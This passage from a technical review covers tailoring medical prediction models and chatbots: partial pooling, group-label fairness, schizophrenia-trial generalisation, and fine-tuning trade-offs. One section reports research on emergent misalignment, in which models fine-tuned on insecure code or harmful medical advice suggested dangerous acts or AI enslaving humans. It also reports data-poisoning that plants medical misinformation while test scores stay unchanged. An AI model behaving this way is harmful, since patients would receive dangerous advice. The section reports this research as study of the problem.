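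Partial pooling is also best only on average across subgroups, and it can give a poor estimate for an unusual group. If pregnant patients had a true rate of 50%, pooling 39 of them with a weight of 0.32 would give an estimate of about 36% on average. The typical error would be 14 points, compared with 8 points using only their own data. So a developer who has medical reasons to expect a group to be very different should keep it out of the pool.

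### Two conditions for fair use

A real prediction model uses dozens of facts at once, so there is no single *δ* to compare with a sample size. Developers often add group labels, such as sex and age band, to the inputs and check that the average error falls. In *When Personalization Harms Performance*, Suriyakumar, Ghassemi and Ustun (2022) argue that this check is too weak, because patients who disclose something about themselves, such as HIV status, should get more accurate predictions in return.

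They propose two conditions for the fair use of group labels. Let *h* be the tailored model and *h*₀ a general model that ignores group membership. *R* is the error rate in group *g*:

- *R*(*h* with label *g*) ≤ *R*(*h*₀), so no group does worse than under the general model.
- *R*(*h* with label *g*) ≤ *R*(*h* with label *g*′) for every other group *g*′, so no group would do better under another group's predictions.

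To check whether the tailored model predicts worse for any group than a general model would, the developer trains one more model of the same type on the same patients, without the group labels. She then compares the two models' errors in each group, using patients that neither model has seen. To check whether a group would get more accurate predictions under another label, she runs the tailored model again with that group's label changed. With six groups, she makes 6 comparisons with the general model and 30 between labels, so she has to allow for a few bad results by chance.

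Adding group labels to a model can reduce its overall error while increasing the error for some groups. Suriyakumar and colleagues trained two models for sleep apnoea, in which breathing repeatedly stops during sleep, on 1,152 patients. One model had labels for sex and three age bands, and the other did not. The labels reduced the overall error from 20.4% to 19.4%. Women under 30 gained most, with a fall from 38.1% to 26.8%. But the error rose from 19.3% to 21.9% for women over 60 and from 23.9% to 26.7% for men under 30. These errors were measured on the training patients, the setting most favourable to a model with added inputs.

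One reason group labels can worsen predictions for a group is that the model is too simple for the pattern in the data. Additive models, which are common, score each patient by adding a number for sex, a number for age band and so on. Suriyakumar and colleagues invented a case with 101 patients in which all the young men and older women have a disease and no young women or older men do. A model that ignores age and sex predicts that everyone is healthy and makes 50 errors. The best additive model raises the score for being young and for being female, which correctly identifies the young men and older women. But young women get both increases, so the model wrongly predicts disease in all 24 of them. These are its only errors, but the model that ignores age and sex made none in this group.

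Another cause is the way developers choose between versions of a model. In a second invented example, the model can use only one of two diagnostic tests. The first test cuts total errors from 40 to 25 but leaves group A's errors at 20. The second cuts group A's errors from 20 to 10 but reduces the total only to 30. A developer who compares only the totals would choose the first test, even though the second is better for group A.

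### Results in clinical data

Suriyakumar and colleagues then tested six clinical datasets, training on 80% of the patients and measuring errors on the rest. When they used logistic regression (a standard additive model) with simple group labels, at least one group did significantly worse under the tailored model in at least four of the six datasets. They also trained a model for each group using only that group's patients. The table gives the change in accuracy compared with the general model, in percentage points. The number of training patients per group is the total number of training patients divided by the number of groups, but the real groups are uneven in size.

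| Dataset | Training patients per group | Labels added, average | Separate models, average | Separate models, best group | Separate models, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coronary artery disease | 36 | −1.3 | +2.6 | +10.6 | −8.4 |
| Sleep apnoea | 154 | −1.0 | +7.0 | +21.7 | −7.8 |
| Cardiac care, eICU records | 268 | −0.4 | −0.9 | +13.0 | −8.6 |
| Cardiac care, MIMIC records | 1,058 | +0.3 | +2.2 | +7.9 | 0.0 |
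| Intensive-care deaths, by HIV status and age | 1,559 | 0.0 | +0.4 | +3.5 | −23.3 |
| Intensive-care deaths, by sex and age | 3,382 | −0.2 | +3.2 | +20.8 | −0.6 |

On average, adding labels barely changed the quality of predictions for new patients, and in four datasets it made them slightly worse. The apparent gain in the sleep apnoea example did not carry over to patients outside the training data. Separate models did better on average in five of the six datasets, but they also produced the largest losses.

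Losses were generally larger where groups had fewer training patients. Where groups averaged more than 1,000 training patients, the worst-off group usually lost little or nothing, while in the three smallest datasets it lost about eight points. The dataset divided by HIV status is an exception, but probably few of its patients had HIV, so its smallest group was probably far below the average of 1,559. The results for coronary artery disease are weak evidence either way, because testing on 20% of 181 patients leaves about nine per group, and one patient can change a group's result by about ten points.

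*A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance* (2021) reports a larger experiment with a similar result. The experiment compared a single model trained on everyone with alternatives such as training a separate model for each group, sampling the groups equally, and using methods designed to minimise the worst group's error. None of the alternatives consistently beat the single model on average performance, performance in each group or performance in the worst-off group. An alternative sometimes helped a particular group, but the experiment gave no clear rule for predicting when.

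A model trained only on a small subgroup can still predict better for that subgroup, as an audit of predictions for kidney patients shows. Suriyakumar and colleagues predicted deaths among 2,066 critically ill patients who needed continuous dialysis, using labels for sex and race (Black, white or other). Adding the labels reduced the average error by 1.4 points. Error fell by 8.1 points for white men but rose by 2.7 points for Black men and 1.9 points for men in the "other" category. It fell by 3.5 points for Black women, but the model was still wrong for 55.5% of them, which is worse than chance. A model trained only on Black women improved accuracy for them by about 33 points.

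This fits the break-even formula, since a separate model can still be worthwhile for a group with few patients if the general model is inaccurate enough for that group. The size of the gain is uncertain because the whole test set had only about 400 patients in six groups.

Suriyakumar and colleagues recommend giving each group whichever available model predicts best for it, which can mean returning a group to the general model. On the patients used for the comparison, this cannot make predictions worse than the general model's. The developer should then confirm the choice on new patients, because when three models are compared on a small sample, the best result is partly due to chance.

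### Showing that a group has gained

That comparison is hard to make for a small group. Suppose a tailored model is right and the general model wrong for 10% of a group's patients, and the reverse is true for 5%, so tailoring improves accuracy by five percentage points. In a test on 39 patients, the standard error of the difference is about six points, so the test could easily show no gain or a loss. A test with the conventional 80% chance of detecting the gain needs about 470 patients.

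In a very small group, even wrong predictions for every patient may not be enough evidence that a model does worse for that group. If half of all patients get a wrong prediction, all four patients in a group of four would get one by chance one time in 16, which is too often to be statistically significant. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) calculates how extreme a disparity must be at each group size before it counts as evidence.

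The problem grows with the number of attributes. *When Machine Learning Gets Personal* (2025) considers an auditor who has one record for each of eight billion people and wants to verify that a tailored model improves predictions by 0.01 in every group. Under the paper's assumptions about how much the gains vary, once the model uses 23 or more yes/no attributes, every possible test has a worst-case error probability above 25%, where guessing would give 50%. A connected health record easily supplies that many attributes, so nobody could reliably confirm that a model using one improves predictions for every group.

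### Five schizophrenia trials

All these comparisons stay within one dataset. A clinic that buys a model also needs to know whether it works on patients from somewhere else. The best-known test of this is *Illusory generalizability of clinical prediction models* (Chekroud, Hawrilenko and colleagues, 2024), which Konigorski and colleagues cite for its finding that models failed outside their own trial.

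Chekroud and colleagues used five trials of antipsychotic drugs for schizophrenia. One trial enrolled teenagers, one enrolled older adults, one enrolled adults in their first episode, and two enrolled adults with chronic illness. The researchers tried to predict which of the 1,513 patients would be in remission, defined as having only mild core symptoms, after four weeks. The trials used the same symptom scale and kept similar records, so moving a model between them was an easier test than moving one between ordinary clinics.

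The model was an elastic net, a form of regression that shrinks the influence of unhelpful inputs towards zero. It used 217 inputs, including symptoms, psychiatric history and blood tests. The trial of older adults had only 99 patients, fewer than half the number of inputs.

Chekroud and colleagues measured balanced accuracy, the average of the model's accuracy among patients who reached remission and its accuracy among those who did not. Random guessing scores 0.50 regardless of how common remission is.

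| Patients used for the test | Mean balanced accuracy | Range | Tests better than chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same patients as in training | 0.72 | 0.66–0.77 | 5 of 5 |
| Other patients from the same trial | 0.60 | 0.56–0.67 | 3 of 5 |
| Patients from a different trial | 0.54 | 0.48–0.61 | 3 of 20 |
| The fifth trial, after training on the other four | 0.54 | 0.50–0.58 | 2 of 5 |

The figures for other patients from the same trial come from cross-validation. The researchers divided each trial's patients into ten groups, trained the model on nine, tested it on the tenth, and repeated this until they had tested on every group.

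Balanced accuracy was 0.18 lower in a different trial than among the training patients, but 0.12 of that fall already appeared among new patients from the same trial. The model had fitted chance patterns in its training data, which is called overfitting, so it would have predicted less accurately even for new patients at the same hospital. The remaining 0.06 came with the change of trial.

Chekroud and colleagues suggest three explanations for the failure across trials. The patients may have differed too much, the trials may not have recorded the facts that matter, or outcomes may depend on details of each trial, such as how it recruited people. A model cannot learn the effect of a detail that is the same for everyone in its training data.

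Hieronymus, Hieronymus and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Remission in Schizophrenia Using Machine Learning*, offer a simpler explanation, that 217 inputs were too many. They obtained 18 placebo-controlled trials from the same archive, including all five of Chekroud's, and kept 33 inputs: 30 symptom ratings, age, sex, and whether the patient received a drug or placebo. They mixed patients from all the trials before dividing them into training and test sets of the same sizes as Chekroud's, so the test patients came from the same trials as the training patients. The elastic net scored 0.58. When they added 184 columns of random numbers to bring the total back to 217 inputs, it scored 0.54, the same as in Chekroud's study. A random forest's score fell from 0.61 to 0.53 when they added 104 such columns.

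Useless inputs alone can therefore produce the failure that Chekroud and colleagues attributed largely to differences between trials. With the 33 inputs, a combination of five models scored 0.60 after training on 384 patients and 0.63 after training on 4,384. It scored 0.68 on 1,508 patients from three further trials not used in training. Hieronymus and colleagues also left out each of the 18 trials in turn, and 16 of the results were within the range expected by chance if the trials were interchangeable.

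They do not claim to have ruled out differences between trials. The three further trials had no placebo group and fewer dropouts, which may have made remission easier to predict. The models may also have relied on how close patients started to the cut-off for remission, a trivial predictor because those who start closer are more likely to cross it. A score of 0.68 is still far too low to guide treatment, but reaching it in new trials suggests that prediction across trials is possible.

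### Does a narrow model pay a price elsewhere?

Konigorski and colleagues make a stronger claim than Chekroud did. They write that optimising a model for personalised predictions in one context "inherently reduces" its ability to generalise to new ones, and they call this a structural limitation. Their evidence is Chekroud's study, in which they say AUC fell from above 0.70 to about 0.50. But the published figures are balanced accuracies, not AUCs, and the 0.72 comes from the patients used to train the model. A fair comparison shows a fall from 0.60 to 0.54.

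Even the corrected fall is not evidence that narrow training makes a model less robust, because a broadly trained model would have to do better in the new context to show that. When Chekroud and colleagues pooled four trials to predict the fifth, the mean was 0.54, the same as for models trained on a single trial. In terms of the three claims about tailoring, both kinds of model appear to have failed in a new context. The result shows that good performance in one trial is a poor guide to performance in another.

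The best defence of Konigorski and colleagues' claim is that Chekroud's comparison could not have detected a loss of accuracy, because both kinds of model were close to guessing and had little accuracy to lose. The pooled models also had the same 217 inputs, which may have cancelled any benefit of breadth. This is a good objection, but it means that the study cited for the claim does not support it.

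A hypothetical example also shows how tailoring a model to one clinic can make it less accurate at another. Suppose the true rate of some outcome is 30% at one clinic and 50% at a second, and a model must give one number for both. Predicting 30% is exactly right for the first clinic but 20 points too low for the second, while predicting 40% is off by 10 points at each. Konigorski and colleagues make a similar point when they say that models overfit to local peculiarities that do not transfer.

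This drawback disappears, however, if the model's inputs include which clinic the patient attends, because it can then predict 30% for one clinic and 50% for the other. The argument therefore depends on contexts that differ and a model that cannot tell them apart, or has too little data to learn the difference. Those conditions are common in medicine, but they are not inherent in personalisation. Konigorski and colleagues themselves list sufficient information about the patient and her context, together with a sufficiently complex model, as one way to get personalisation right. When that information is missing, they propose running a trial on the single patient.

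Coutts, Mena and colleagues (2025) provide a more informative comparison in *Ensuring generalizability and clinical utility in mental health care applications*, because their models had learned something. They trained one model on 594 people with established schizophrenia (average age 41) and another on 323 people in a first episode of psychosis (average age 26). Each model used 91 facts to predict remission after three months. They then tested each model on the other group.

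| Training patients | Balanced accuracy, established schizophrenia | Balanced accuracy, first episode |
|---|---|---|
| Established schizophrenia | 0.690 | 0.635 |
| First episode | 0.657 | 0.624 |

The figures for a model's own group come from cross-validation. Among people with established schizophrenia, the model trained on that group outperformed the outside model by 0.033. Among first-episode patients, the outside model did slightly better. It was trained on nearly twice as many people, which may have made up for their coming from a different group, much as the population's rate predicts better than a small subgroup's own data. These figures suggest that narrow training does not inherently ruin a model for other patients.

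The choice of outcome mattered, though, because the models predicted a 25% reduction in symptoms only weakly, and those predictions did not transfer to the other group. Remission was also more common in the first-episode group (68% against 31%), so the model from the established group overestimated first-episode patients' chance of not reaching remission. A hospital can often correct this kind of error by adjusting the probabilities to its own remission rate, without retraining the model.

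Differences in performance within a group were sometimes larger than the drop when a model was applied to a different group. In the established group, the model trained on that group scored 0.710 for men and 0.633 for women, although it had each patient's sex as an input. The sample was 71% male, which may partly explain the gap. Coutts and colleagues also found a difference between drugs, with scores of 0.744 for patients on risperidone and 0.631 for those on perphenazine. Judging the model robust because it worked in another patient population could therefore overlook its weaker performance for women in the first one.

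### From prediction models to chatbots

None of the models in these studies was a chatbot, so their numbers do not apply directly to chatbots. A schizophrenia model learns everything from a few hundred or a few thousand patients, while a tailored chatbot starts from an already trained general model. The insulin clinic therefore cannot use the break-even point of 84 patients to work out how many conversations it needs for fine-tuning. Fine-tuning is perhaps closer to partial pooling, because a short training run on a few examples usually leaves most of the general model's behaviour unchanged.

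Some causes of failure are also less likely in a chatbot. A language model can treat young women as a distinct case, rather than only adding one number for "young" and another for "female". The 184 columns of random numbers did harm through training, and facts typed into a chatbot's profile do not retrain it, so if irrelevant facts make its answers worse, they must do so in some other way.

The problem with choosing a version by its average score also applies to chatbots. If the clinic compares three versions of its assistant on all its patients together, it will tend to choose the one that suits the largest group, even if that version gives pregnant women poor answers. The estimates in the break-even calculation also apply to the clinic's statistics, such as the share of acceptable answers in a small subgroup. Partial pooling can make those scores less noisy, but it will also make a subgroup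 with unusually bad answers look closer to average than it is.

Both fair-use conditions make sense for a chatbot too. The clinic can put the same pregnant patients' questions to both the general and the tailored model, and it can change "type 2" to "type 1" in a profile to see whether the answers improve under the wrong label. The main obstacle is grading the answers. With six groups, 470 patients in each and two answers per patient, clinicians would have to grade about 5,600 answers just to find out whether each group does at least as well with the tailored model as with the general one.

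## Fine-tuning on narrow medical data and what the model loses

Fine-tuning a chatbot on one group's questions can change its answers to questions outside the training set. If the insulin clinic trains its assistant on type 2 diabetes, the man with type 1 may get better or worse advice than before. Researchers have now compared several medical models with the general models they started from, both inside and outside the target area, which is the comparison needed to check the trade-off claim.

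### How fine-tuning works

The developer first collects example questions, each with the answer she wants. A program runs the model on a question followed by the wanted answer, and at each word it records what probability the model gave to the word that actually comes next. From these probabilities it calculates the loss,

*L*(*θ*) = −Σ log *p*(*yₜ* | *q*, *y*₁ … *yₜ*₋₁; *θ*)

where *yₜ* is word *t* of the wanted answer and the sum runs over every word of every answer. A word with a probability of 10% adds 2.3 to the loss, and a word with a probability of 50% adds 0.7.

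The program works out whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower the loss, then moves the weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. It does this for a small batch of examples at a time and usually goes through the whole set two or three times.

Continued pre-training applies the same procedure to documents such as guidelines, and counts every word towards the loss. In reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to each question, and the program makes the answers that scored highly more probable.

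Fine-tuning minimises the loss only on the examples the developer chose. If those examples include no pregnant patients, the model's answers to such patients can get worse without raising the loss, so the procedure does nothing to prevent this.

### Why answers to other questions change

Inside the model, each layer multiplies a matrix of weights, *W*, by a list of numbers, *x*, that represents the text so far. A training step on one example changes *W* by −*η g x*ᵀ, where *η* is the step size and *g* measures how the loss depends on the layer's output. For a different question, represented by *x*′, the layer's output therefore changes by

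−*η g* (*x*ᵀ*x*′)

The term in brackets measures how much the two questions' representations overlap in that layer, and it is zero only if they have nothing in common. A type 1 patient's message about high morning blood sugar probably has a similar representation to a type 2 patient's, so a training step that adjusts one answer adjusts the other by nearly as much. A question about boiling eggs overlaps far less with either, so each step changes its answer less, but small changes can add up over thousands of steps.

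This calculation describes one step in one layer, while a real model has dozens of interacting layers. It does explain why fine-tuning can help patients outside the target group as well as harm them, because the overlap helps whenever the same change suits both patients.

### Adapters

Changing every weight takes a lot of computer memory. Edward Hu and colleagues introduced a cheaper method in 2021, low-rank adaptation or LoRA, which freezes the original weights *W*₀ and trains a small addition:

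*W* = *W*₀ + *BA*

If *W*₀ has *m* rows and *n* columns, *B* has *m* rows and *r* columns and *A* has *r* rows and *n* columns. The rank *r* is a small number such as 16. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, full fine-tuning adjusts 16.8 million weights, while *B* and *A* with a rank of 16 together contain 131,072, less than 1% as many. *B* starts as all zeros, so the tuned model is identical to the general one when training begins. Most versions also multiply *BA* by a fixed scaling factor, which affects how fast the model learns.

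The pair of matrices is called an adapter. The clinic can store it as a separate file and remove it to get the general model back exactly.

Although an adapter has few weights, it can affect the model's answers to many questions. It adds *BAx* to the layer's output, where *A* reduces the input *x* to *r* numbers and *B* turns those numbers into a change in the output. The output stays the same only if all *r* numbers are zero, and nothing in the training makes them zero for patients outside the group.

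### Six models trained on the same medical data

In *Fully Open Meditron*, Theimer-Lienhard, El-Amin and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned six general models on about 600,000 medical questions and answers, nearly two-thirds of which another language model had written. The researchers tested each model before and after fine-tuning on five medical tests, four with multiple-choice questions and one with open-ended health conversations. They also ran three general tests: hard multiple-choice questions from many subjects, school science questions, and instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit.

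The table gives the change in percentage points. The number after each name is the model's size in billions of weights.

| General model | Medical average | General average | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 70B | +7 | −13 | −24 |
| OLMo 2 32B | +5 | +2 | 0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | +1 | −8 | −23 |
| EuroLLM 22B | +1 | −1 | −10 |
| EuroLLM 9B | +11 | −4 | −9 |
| Apertus 8B | +13 | −6 | −10 |

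The largest model lost the most, with its general average falling from 54.10 to 40.74 and its instruction-following score from 64.70 to 41.04. OLMo's general average rose slightly, from 55.19 to 56.89.

The models that gained most in medicine were not the ones that lost most elsewhere, which suggests that the gains did not cause the losses. Gemma gained one point in medicine and lost eight elsewhere, while OLMo gained five and lost nothing. All six models trained on the same data, so its narrowness cannot explain the differences between them, although it may well contribute to the losses. The starting model and the training settings evidently matter a great deal.

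A medical chatbot does not need to answer law questions, so part of the loss may be harmless. The drop in instruction-following is more worrying because the clinic depends on standing instructions such as "ask about pregnancy before discussing doses". The fine-tuned model may skip that question and discuss doses without knowing that the patient is pregnant.

Fine-tuned models may retain some of the knowledge they appear to have forgotten. When Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues removed the guideline questions from Apertus 70B's training data, its score on the hard multiple-choice test fell further, from 32.80 to 12.77, where guessing would give about 10. Training on fewer medical questions is unlikely to make a model forget more physics, so the model had probably stopped giving its answers in a usable form.

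The style of the training answers also mattered. When a different language model wrote answers on the same medical subject matter, Apertus 70B's general average was 49.3 instead of 40.7. But its score on open-ended health conversations fell to 14.4, compared with 32.3 for the general model.

### Mixing in general data

The usual remedy for forgetting is replay, which means adding general examples to the training set so that they count towards the loss too. Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues tried this with Apertus 70B, adding a 10% subset of a public collection of general instructions. The instruction-following score recovered to 61.92, and the three general tests averaged 50.1. (The paper's text gives the recovered general average as 49.85, but in its results table that number is the medical average.)

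With replay, the model largely kept its medical gains on exam questions, and some scores even rose, but its score on open-ended health conversations dropped from 40.14 to 32.58, almost back to the general model's 32.28. The paper's description of the medical gains as largely preserved therefore fits only the exam questions. In direct comparisons on clinical questions, judged by a language model, the tuned model's win rate against the general model (counting ties as half) fell from 79.6% to 57.7% with replay. These conversational results matter more for a chatbot than the exam results, so replay was a fix with a serious drawback here.

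It is unclear how informative the judge's preferences are. On harmlessness, the answers it preferred scored only 0.03 points higher on a five-point scale than those it rejected, compared with a gap of 0.76 for human raters. Its preferences therefore provide very little evidence about safety.

Xue, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *Doctor Sun*, put most of the general data at the end of training. They trained a Chinese and English medical model on about 300,000 medical examples, then on another 250,000 examples, 80% of them general. They argue that mixing medical and general data from the start wastes computation, because a larger medical set then needs a larger general set alongside it.

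### Training on one country's guidelines

Outside tests are more informative for a clinic when they include medicine. In *Teaching LLMs Brazilian Healthcare*, Abonizio, Lopes and colleagues (2026) continued pre-training Qwen2.5, a general model with 14 billion weights, on text that other language models had rewritten from 178 official guidelines of Brazil's public health system. The rewrites were paraphrases, encyclopaedia-style articles, and questions with answers.

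One in-group test used true-or-false statements about the guidelines. Half were false because one detail, such as a dose, had been changed, so guessing would score 50%. The other in-group test used open-ended questions. Of the five outside tests, three covered other medical questions in Portuguese, one used university entrance exams, and one measured instruction-following.

In the replay runs, half of the training text was general web text. All scores are percentages.

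| Language models writing the training text | Method | True/false statements | Open-ended questions | Outside average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| – | No training | 59.4 | 27.9 | 68.8 |
| One | Full fine-tuning | 69.6 | 66.3 | 66.9 |
| One | LoRA | 67.2 | 65.2 | 62.8 |
| One | Full, with replay | 63.8 | 65.6 | 67.4 |
| Four | Full fine-tuning | 71.1 | 86.3 | 64.1 |
| Four | LoRA | 70.3 | 77.1 | 61.1 |
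| Four | Full, with replay | 69.2 | 80.0 | 64.3 |

With one writer, full fine-tuning raised scores on the true/false statements by ten points and lowered scores on the outside tests by two. The average of the three outside medical tests also fell, from 63.2 to 61.7 with one writer and to 59.5 with four. This is evidence for the trade-off claim, because the general model was scored on the same outside tests. Whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends on how many users come from outside the group.

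Replay helped little. With one writer, it recovered half a point on the outside tests but lost almost six points on the true/false statements, and with four writers it recovered almost nothing. The replayed text was mostly English, while four of the outside tests were in Portuguese, so Portuguese text might have worked better.

LoRA did worse than full fine-tuning on every measure in the table. This is surprising, because *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Biderman et al., 2024) reported that adapters forget less. Abonizio and colleagues suggest that adapters can introduce strong new directions into the weights that full fine-tuning does not, and that these disrupt unrelated tasks, but they did not test this directly. LoRA results also depend heavily on settings such as the rank and the step size, and the comparison covers only one general model. Even so, it shows that developers should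 not assume an adapter is the safe choice.

These averages don't show that the model became more inclined to agree after continued pre-training. Half of the statements were true, and the general model called 49.9% of all the statements true. After continued pre-training, that share rose to 58.9%. This matters because a patient who asks the chatbot to confirm a wrong dose needs it to disagree. Reinforcement learning on true/false statements lowered the share to 53.0% in the best version.

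The trained model also used documents less well. Given guideline passages retrieved by keyword search, the general model judged 90.0% of the statements correctly, compared with 73.9% for the model trained on text from four writers. The trained model seems to have relied on what it learned in training even when it was given the right passage. Reinforcement learning fixed this too, raising the score to 95.3%.

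The general model scored 90.0% with retrieval, while the best fine-tuned model scored 83.9% without it, which weakens the case for fine-tuning. When the facts are already written down, retrieval may help more than retraining does. It also leaves the model's weights unchanged, as a patient profile does.

### Merging and routing

A developer can also blend the tuned weights with the originals. In *The First Specialized Language Model for Nursing*, Khondaker, Harrington and Shehata (2025) trained an adapter for Med42, a medical model with 8 billion weights, on 125,000 exam-style questions. They then merged the result with Med42 at a merging proportion of 60%. The merged model scored above 76% on 1,726 questions that nurses wrote in the style of the North American licensing exam, while Med42 scored below 70%. Across nine general medical tests, the merged model averaged 71.01, compared with 72.41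 for Med42.

That loss is small compared with the gain of more than six points. These scores are for the merged model, so they do not show how much the merging helped.

It is less clear whether the nursing model learned nursing or the style of the exam. On nursing questions taken from the general medical tests, it averaged 69.77 and Med42 averaged 69.96. But this average weights six categories equally, and one of them, anatomy, seems to have only about five questions, because every model scored 20%, 40% or 60% on it. Without anatomy, the nursing model leads Med42 by nearly four points.

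Manzari, Asgariandehkordi and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Spectral LoRA*, replace the single adapter with several smaller ones. A router, itself a small trained layer, scores the adapters for each input and activates only the best few. The output is

*y* = *W*₀*x* + Σ *R*(*x*)ᵢ *s BᵢAᵢx*

where *R*(*x*)ᵢ is the router's weight for adapter *i*, which is zero for the inactive ones, and *s* is the scaling factor. Training on new data changes only the adapters that the router activates for it, so what the others have learned stays intact.

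One study trained models to answer questions about medical images, first using eye images and then pathology images. After 15 passes through the pathology data, an ordinary adapter had lost more than 50% of its accuracy on the eye images, and an earlier routed design had lost more than 20%. The study's own design, which starts each adapter from a different part of the original weights, lost 5%.

The experiment measured how much the model forgot of the first medical dataset, but not whether it lost any of the general model's abilities. The router's task was also easy, because an eye scan looks nothing like a pathology slide. Routing chatbot users by patient group could be harder, since two people with different types of diabetes may send nearly identical messages.

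### A diabetes model tested only on diabetes

All of these studies narrow a model by profession, country or dataset. The insulin clinic needs evidence on patient subgroups, but there is less of it. The closest example is *Personalized Diabetes Treatment Support Using Large Language Models Fine-Tuned on Electronic Health Records* (He, Zhang and Li, 2026), which used the records of 20,619 diabetes outpatients at one Chinese hospital.

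They trained adapters for three small general models on 80% of the records. The input was the patient's age, sex, diagnosis, complaint and history, and the target output was the tests, drugs and advice that the hospital's doctors had ordered. The finished system could also retrieve guidelines and entries from the hospital's database of medical orders.

Five endocrinologists rated 300 recommendations on a scale from 1 to 5. For the best model, fine-tuning raised the average rating for usefulness from 3.44 to 4.78 and for safety from 3.60 to 4.66. For 32 of the 300 recommendations, at least one endocrinologist saw a potential risk, such as inappropriate escalation of treatment. No matching count exists for the general models, so only the safety ratings suggest that fine-tuning reduced the risk.

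Those are large gains, but every test patient had diabetes and attended the hospital that supplied the training data. The results cannot show whether the model got better or worse for diabetes patients elsewhere, or for people without diabetes. Because the inputs were clinical notes, the results also cannot show how the model handles a patient's own words. Advice to a small group, such as pregnant patients, could have been poor without lowering the average ratings much.

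He et al. report that the output could be harmful for some patients with complex records, and they suggest that the training data contained too few such patients. They give no separate scores for these patients, so the size of the problem is unknown.

One of their examples also raises doubts about what the model had learned. A 68-year-old man with type 2 diabetes and high blood lipids came for a follow-up visit. The tuned model recommended 11 units of a particular insulin once a day, exactly as in his record, although the printed input mentions no insulin and no dose. The model may have retrieved the dose from the order database or memorised it in training, but cannot have worked it out from his age and diagnosis. It also omitted the atorvastatin that his doctor had prescribed for his lipids.

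The general model answered the same case with a short essay on managing diabetes, while the tuned model wrote a list of orders, as the hospital's doctors do. The endocrinologists were not told which model had written which answer, but they could probably tell from the style. Some of the improvement in the ratings may therefore reflect a more familiar format.

He and colleagues already have both the general and the tuned model, so testing them on other patients would mainly cost the endocrinologists' time.

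### Training on bad medical advice

Fine-tuning on consistently bad data can change a model's behaviour in areas unrelated to the training topic, an effect known as emergent misalignment. Betley, Warncke and colleagues discovered it by fine-tuning GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code and no warning to the user (*Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, 2026). In response to questions on other topics, such as what to do when bored, the tuned model sometimes produced suggestions of dangerous acts or statements that AI should enslave humans. On a selected set of questions, it gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, while the original model almost never did.

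Turner, Soligo and colleagues produced the same effect with bad medical advice in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They fine-tuned models on ordinary health questions paired with harmful answers, and on similar datasets of reckless financial and sporting advice. The resulting models gave coherent but misaligned answers to unrelated questions up to 40% of the time. Training only a rank-1 adapter, the smallest possible, also produced the effect.

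One explanation is that a model can fit bad medical answers equally well by learning thousands of separate errors or by shifting towards the sort of speaker who gives harmful advice in general. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a paper by OpenAI researchers, reports evidence for this broader shift. The researchers found that a pattern of internal activity linked to toxic characters, in fiction and elsewhere, became stronger in the misaligned models. Further training on a few hundred good examples largely reversed the misalignment.

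These findings do not show that good medical data does harm. In the original experiment, a model trained just as narrowly on secure code did not become misaligned, and neither did one trained on insecure code that users had requested for teaching a security class. The misalignment therefore came from training on answers that harmed users who had not asked for anything harmful, rather than from narrow training or flawed code alone.

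A clinic's data will rarely be bad in such a consistent way. Scattered mistakes, such as outdated doses in old records, are more likely to teach the model those particular mistakes than to change its character. But they can be hard to detect. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), Alber and colleagues replaced 0.001% of the words in a training set with medical misinformation. The resulting models repeated medical errors more often, yet scored as well on the usual medical tests as models trained on the original data. That percentage does not carry over to fine-tuning, which uses far less text than the initial training they studied.

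Checking training data by hand is worthwhile but difficult when the dataset is large. The Meditron training data includes about 385,000 generated items. A panel of four physicians reviewed three sample questions and answers for each template used to generate them. Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues acknowledge that this review can catch systematic errors but not errors in individual items.

### Are medical models steadier when the wording changes?

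Fine-tuning might make a chatbot more robust to rewording, because a model that has seen a fact in many phrasings should recognise it in a new one. The Brazilian results fit this idea, since accuracy on open-ended questions rose from 66.3% to 86.3% when four language models wrote the training text instead of one. But the four models also produced four times as much text, so the gain may come partly from the extra training. Abonizio and colleagues also did not ask the same question in several wordings, which would have tested the idea directly.

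Santhosh, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Analysis of Large Language Models in Healthcare*, credit the medical model ChatDoctor with better "contextual reliability" than general models, which did better at answering structured questions. They measured how closely each model's summary of a clinical note matched a reference summary, so a model can score well and still change its advice when a patient rewords a question or misspells a drug.

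The evidence on the other side is also weaker than it looks. In *CLINIC*, Ghosh, Sridhar and colleagues (2025) tested 13 models in 15 languages and concluded that medical models are less consistent. To test consistency, they mentioned a risk factor, such as a family history, and then stated that it did not apply. The answer should not change, so they scored how similar the answers were with and without the addition. A model that gives the same wrong answer both times therefore gets full marks. The test measures whether a model can disregard a cancelled fact, which is a useful skill but different from coping with new wording.

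Size also explains much of the gap. The table gives the range of scores in each group, where 1 means identical answers.

| Models | Widely used languages, such as English and Hindi | Languages with little training text, such as Hausa and Nepali |
|---|---|---|
| Three commercial general models | 0.746–0.781 | 0.725–0.743 |
| Four large open general models | 0.745–0.753 | 0.679–0.681 |
| Three medical models | 0.657–0.731 | 0.573–0.620 |
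| Three small general models | 0.626–0.694 | 0.532–0.595 |

The medical models, which are fairly small at about 8 billion weights each, were less consistent than the large general models but mostly more consistent than the small ones. Ghosh and colleagues did not compare each medical model with the general model it came from, so their results do not isolate the effect of medical training.

They also told the models to say so when they were unsure, and measured how often a model declined instead of answering wrongly. In Russian, Vietnamese and Bengali, the medical models did this 40% to 42% of the time and the small general models 71% to 91%, a gap that size does not explain. Perhaps training on exam questions, which always have an answer, teaches a model always to give one. That would also fit the drop in instruction-following in most of the Meditron models, but it is a guess without the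 matching general models for comparison.

In the most direct test of rewording, *Open (Clinical) LLMs are Sensitive to Instruction Phrasings* (2024), Ceballos-Arroyo and colleagues had doctors write their own instructions for the same clinical tasks, then ran general and medical models on each version. Performance varied with the phrasing for all the models, especially the medical ones. The models are now old, and their training data may have phrased instructions in only a few ways, so a clinic that trains on varied wording might get a more consistent chatbot.

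## Tailoring by patient profile, memory or assigned role

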